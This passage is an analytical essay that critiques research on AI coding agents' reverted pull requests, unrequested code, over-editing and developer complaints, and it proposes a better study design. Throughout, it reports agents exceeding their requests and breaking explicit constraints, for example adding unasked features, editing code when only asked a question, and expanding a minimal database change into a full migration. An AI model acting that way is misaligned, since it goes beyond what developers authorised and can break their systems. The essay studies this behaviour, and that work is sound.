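| Functional incorrectness | 22.13% | An unrequested error handler drops some orders | Commas split company names across columns |
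| Code quality issues | 17.71% | The agent adds a set of classes for export formats nobody uses | The export repeats code that the project already has |
| Dependency management problems | 12.47% | The agent installs a library it does not need | The export needs a library, and the agent picks an incompatible version |

Copilot probably influences these shares more than any other agent. It opened about 15% of the pull requests in AIDev's popular projects, but because 7.6% of its pull requests had a reverting commit, it would account for about 42% of all pull requests with one. Codex opened nearly two thirds of the pull requests but would account for only about 17% of those with a reverting commit. Unless the researchers balanced their sample by agent, the causes they found come mostly from pull requests by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude.

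### Are scope and context the main problem?

Oukay and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with managing scope and understanding context, rather than with purely functional defects. Nearly four in five of the reverting commits did have some cause other than functional incorrectness, but this does not show that scope was the main problem.

The percentages fit 111 and 110 cases out of 497, so the top category leads by one commit. The 95% margin of error on 22.33% is about 3.7 percentage points, so a second sample of the same size could easily reverse the order.

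The top category also combines overengineering with side effects. Overengineering means building more than the task needs, while a side effect can come from code that somebody requested. For example, if the export locks the orders table, the agent has built the requested feature badly without adding anything extra, so this counts as a broken part.

Separating the two would not isolate unwanted extras either. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines overengineering more narrowly, as unnecessary abstraction or architectural complexity, such as classes, options or wrappers that the reference solution does not need. The changed date format is a single line with no new structure, so it would not count. An annotator would have to label it a side effect, like the locked table.

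Even if all 111 cases were unwanted extras, the other three categories in the table cover 52% of the commits, and the table shows that some of those could be extras too. The share of unwanted extras could therefore be higher or lower than 22.33%. "Context" is harder to test because it could cover almost anything, including a badly chosen library or code that duplicates what the project already has.

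### Did the reverts come before or after the merge?

The abstract of Oukay and colleagues' paper is unclear about whether the reverts came before or after the merge. It describes agents' contributions as "judged unsuitable after integration", which suggests after. But it also counts pull requests that "contain" a reverting commit, and a commit inside a pull request normally comes before the merge.

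Suppose the agent changes the date format in its second commit, and the reviewer asks why. The agent restores the old format in a third commit, and the company then merges the pull request. The pull request contains a reverting commit, but the company never had to revert merged code.

Three pieces of evidence suggest that many of the reverts were of this kind. The first is the dataset's size. The AIDev subset that Li and colleagues describe has 33,596 pull requests and 88,576 linked commits, which nearly matches the totals in the revert study. AIDev's tables don't include commits made outside pull requests, so anyone using them alone would find only the reverting commits inside pull requests.

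Projects also left at least a quarter of these pull requests unmerged, judging by the merge rates for Codex, Devin and Copilot in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*. A percentage of all 33,580 pull requests is therefore not a percentage of merged changes.

The gap between agents is also much larger here than in studies of later reverts. Copilot's rate is about 11 times Codex's here, but only about twice Codex's in Kraishan's data on the 90 days after the merge. Reverts during review would explain the difference, because Copilot's pull requests had review records far more often than Codex's, so reviewers had more chances to ask Copilot to undo its work before the merge.

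This evidence is circumstantial, and the timing will remain uncertain until someone traces the 500 commits to the projects' main branches. It would also help to check whose work each commit reversed. If a developer asks an agent to revert a colleague's change, the agent's pull request contains a reverting commit even though the agent's own work was not at fault.

### Why the two percentages cannot be multiplied

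It is tempting to combine the revert rate with the share of the top category:

```text
2.66% × 22.33% = 0.59%
```

The two percentages don't show that projects revert about six in every 1,000 merged agent changes because of unwanted extras. The first is a share of pull requests and the second is a share of commits, and the problems with timing and with the category itself also remain.

Suppose ten pull requests contain reverting commits. Nine of them have one reverting commit each, to fix a bug, and the tenth has nine, all to remove extras. Extras then account for half of the reverting commits (9 of 18) but affect only one of the ten pull requests. Multiplying the share of pull requests that contain reverts by the share of reverting commits that remove extras would give five times the true rate of pull requests with reverted extras. The result would be too low if each bug took several reverting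 commits and each extra took only one.

The 0.59% estimate also leaves out any unrequested additions that projects removed through follow-up fixes or routine cleanup. The true rate could be higher or lower.

### How much of agents' code is unnecessary?

Another approach is to look for unnecessary code, whether or not anyone later removes it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* did this for 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. The tasks came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, and DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages.

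The researchers split each patch into blocks of consecutive changed lines. They removed one block at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. In the CSV example, the changed date format would count as unneeded, but the code that writes the file would not.

They applied the same check to the patches developers wrote for the same tasks. The table gives the average share of a patch's code blocks that were not needed to pass the tests.

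| Benchmark | Agents | Developers |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| DeepSWE | 20.3% | 21.5% |

By this measure, agents write no more unnecessary code than people do. On SWE-bench Verified, the result reverses under a stricter check, with agents doing 4.5 percentage points worse than developers. That check also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, so developers' own code passes almost automatically. Neither version settles whether agents add more unnecessary code than people do.

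The researchers ran extra checks on 3,559 unneeded blocks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 89% changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error on unusual inputs. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix itself and only about 4% while exploring or debugging, so cleaning up debugging code before submitting would leave most of the unneeded code in place.

An "unneeded" block may still be wanted. It may do something the developer requested but the tests do not check, or it may be an addition the project would welcome. The researchers treat the figures as an upper limit on true excess, and they have no human labels showing which blocks a reviewer would remove.

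### What people remove before the merge

Reviewers remove some of the code agents add. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked 12,343 Python methods (named blocks of code that perform one task) that agents had added in 1,664 merged pull requests. They compared the agent's first submission with the merged version, allowing for renamed or moved methods.

Before the merge, 323 of the methods (2.6%) disappeared. About three quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, so no methods could disappear from them. In the 397 that were revised, 9.9% of the methods disappeared before the merge.

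Not all of these deletions removed unwanted extras. Watanabe and colleagues note that a method may be deleted because the requirements changed or because the project already had something similar. They did not record the reason for each deletion or follow the code after the merge.

Extras are hard to spot because the quality of a method's code doesn't show whether the project needs it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which of the methods reviewers would delete, it identified only 2.6% of the deleted ones. In one case, it predicted that a method would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but the project deleted it.

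Many unwanted additions never reach a pull request, because developers object while the agent is still working. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or complained about the agent. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% genuine.

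The table shows four of the categories, with separate figures for agents that run in a code editor and agents that run in a terminal. One episode can belong to several categories.

| What went wrong | All sessions | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
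| It went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Overall, agents went beyond the request less often than they wrote faulty code, but in terminal sessions they did so nearly as often. The two main forms were changing code when the user had only asked a question about it, and adding unrequested infrastructure or design changes to a narrow task.

The 10.2% figure probably leaves out some unrequested work. In one episode, a developer asked for a minimal database change allowing empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Tang and colleagues give this as an example of a broken constraint. The categories also overlap. In 39% of the episodes where the agent went beyond the request, it had also misread what the developer wanted. Gupta's guess that Devin sometimes completed the wrong task would fit the category for misread requests better than the one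 for unrequested work.

Much of the code that agents write is never committed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions that Tang and colleagues also used, reports an "agent coding efficiency" of 44.3% in its April 2026 release and 59.4% in its September release. Tang and colleagues describe the earlier figure as the share of agent-written code that ends up in final commits. The later release covers more than three times as many repositories and has a smaller proportion of Claude Code sessions, so the increase may not mean that agents improved.

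Projects can also stop unwanted work by declining the whole pull request. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that problems with a fix's relevance were the most common reason for declining it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, which examined 600 declined pull requests, reviewers had abandoned 38%, another 23% duplicated existing work, and only 22% had problems in the code itself. These figures are weak evidence about how often agents add unrequested changes to a pull request that is needed, because they describe why whole pull requests were declined.

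### Is there a comparison with people?

No study appears to give the same breakdown of revert causes for people's changes, so even a precise figure for agents would be hard to interpret. If unwanted additions also caused a fifth of the reverts of people's changes, the problem would not be specific to agents.

The nearest equivalent is a 2016 study by Shimagaki and colleagues, but its reasons for reverting do not match the categories used for agents. Later studies compare agents with people but leave out unrequested additions as a cause. Rahman and colleagues tabulate whether and how five other studies of merged agent code classify the purpose of later changes. Two do not classify it, one only checks whether a change is a fix, and two sort commits by type of maintenance.

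*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) directly compared agents' and people's declined pull requests, using one set of reasons for both. It found seven reasons that occurred only for agents, including a lack of confidence in AI-generated code, which accounted for 0.2% of cases. A study of reverts could use the same approach, with the same people classifying agents' and people's changes under one set of causes.

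### Which causes come to light?

Any count of reverts depends on which faults people notice and how they repair them, so it can make unwanted extras look rarer or more common than they are.

Unrequested additions that do no immediate damage can go unnoticed for years, like the error handler that drops a few orders. Tests are also less likely to catch faults in such code. The over-editing study planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in patched code and ran the agents' own tests, which caught 73% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code.

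Reviewers may also remove the most obvious extras before the merge, since an extra, unlike a missing part, is visible in the diff. The extras that remain will tend to be subtle or in projects that merge without review. If one of them causes a failure, a maintainer may record it as a bug, as could have happened with the extra method in the Astropy task from *Adversarial Review*.

Reverting works better for unrequested additions than for other faults. It removes an unwanted setting completely, but it cannot supply missing column headings, and reverting a broken feature takes away something the project still wants. Among the session episodes with a visible resolution, developers took over the work themselves in 13.3% of those where the agent went beyond the request, compared with 5.5% overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that undoing excess work is easier than explaining to the agent what to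 roll back.

Tang and colleagues expect their data to miss a larger share of small coding errors than of overreach and broken constraints, because developers often correct small errors without comment. The true gap between faulty code (17.8%) and overreach (10.2%) may therefore be wider.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose agents' merged changes contain 1,000 faults: 200 extras, 500 broken parts and 300 missing parts. Suppose also that projects revert 20% of the broken parts and 5% of the missing ones. In the table, only the share of extras they revert changes.

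| | Extras reverted | Broken parts reverted | Missing parts reverted | Extras as a share of reverts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Projects revert half of the extras | 100 | 100 | 15 | 47% |
| Projects revert one extra in eight | 25 | 100 | 15 | 18% |

Extras make up 20% of the faults in both rows. But a study of only the reverts could accurately report that extras caused nearly half of them or fewer than a fifth, depending on the row.

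### A study that would give the missing number

A better study would start from merged changes rather than from reverts, and would establish what each developer had asked for before looking at what happened later. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose projects that keep the requests.** Some developers use tools such as SpecStory and Entire.io to save their conversations with agents, and the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed came from these tools. For people's changes, the request would be an issue that somebody else had written. A maintainer who tidies a settings file on their own initiative is not exceeding anyone's instructions.
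2. **Sample merged changes** by agents and people in the same repositories. The researchers would read every change that the project later reverted or fixed, plus a random selection of the rest.
3. **Decide what the request covered.** Coders would do this without knowing who wrote the change or what happened to it. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* offers a model, as it first establishes what the developer authorised and then lists the changes outside it. Under its rules, a question such as "why is this slow?" does not authorise a rewrite, and permission ends when the task is finished.
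4. **Follow each change for a year** in the project's main branch, including partial reverts and repairs made by hand.
5. **Test the suspected cause.** The block-removal method from the over-editing study could be adapted for this. The researchers would take the code as merged, remove only the extra, and rerun whatever had failed. If the invoices work again with the old date format and the rest of the export in place, the date format caused the failure.
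6. **Ask maintainers about the extras that are still there.** A project may have kept an addition because it liked it, or because nobody had noticed it. Only the project can say whether it is unwanted.

The fifth step needs a failure that the researchers can reproduce, so it would not work for an extra that a maintainer removed as a matter of taste. Removing one block at a time can also give a misleading result when two blocks depend on each other.

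The main result would be a simple rate:

```text
merged changes that the project reverted because of an unwanted extra
---------------------------------------------------------------------
                         all merged changes
```

The study would also report how many merged changes contained an unwanted extra. Dividing the number of reverts caused by extras by that total would show how often an extra leads to a revert, which a count of reverts alone can't show.

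The sample would have to be large because the event is rare. Suppose projects revert 2.5% of agents' merged changes, and extras cause a fifth of those reverts. A sample of 10,000 agent changes would then contain about 250 reverts to read, about 50 of them caused by extras. The estimated rate would be 5 per 1,000 changes, with a margin of error of about 1.4. Adding 10,000 changes by people would give the study roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the agents' rate were twice the people's.

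Because changes in the same project are not independent, the study would also need many projects. Tang and colleagues found 20,574 recorded sessions, so there may already be nearly enough suitable records, although many sessions never lead to a merged change. Developers who publish their sessions are mostly early adopters, and private companies may ask agents for different work and check it differently.
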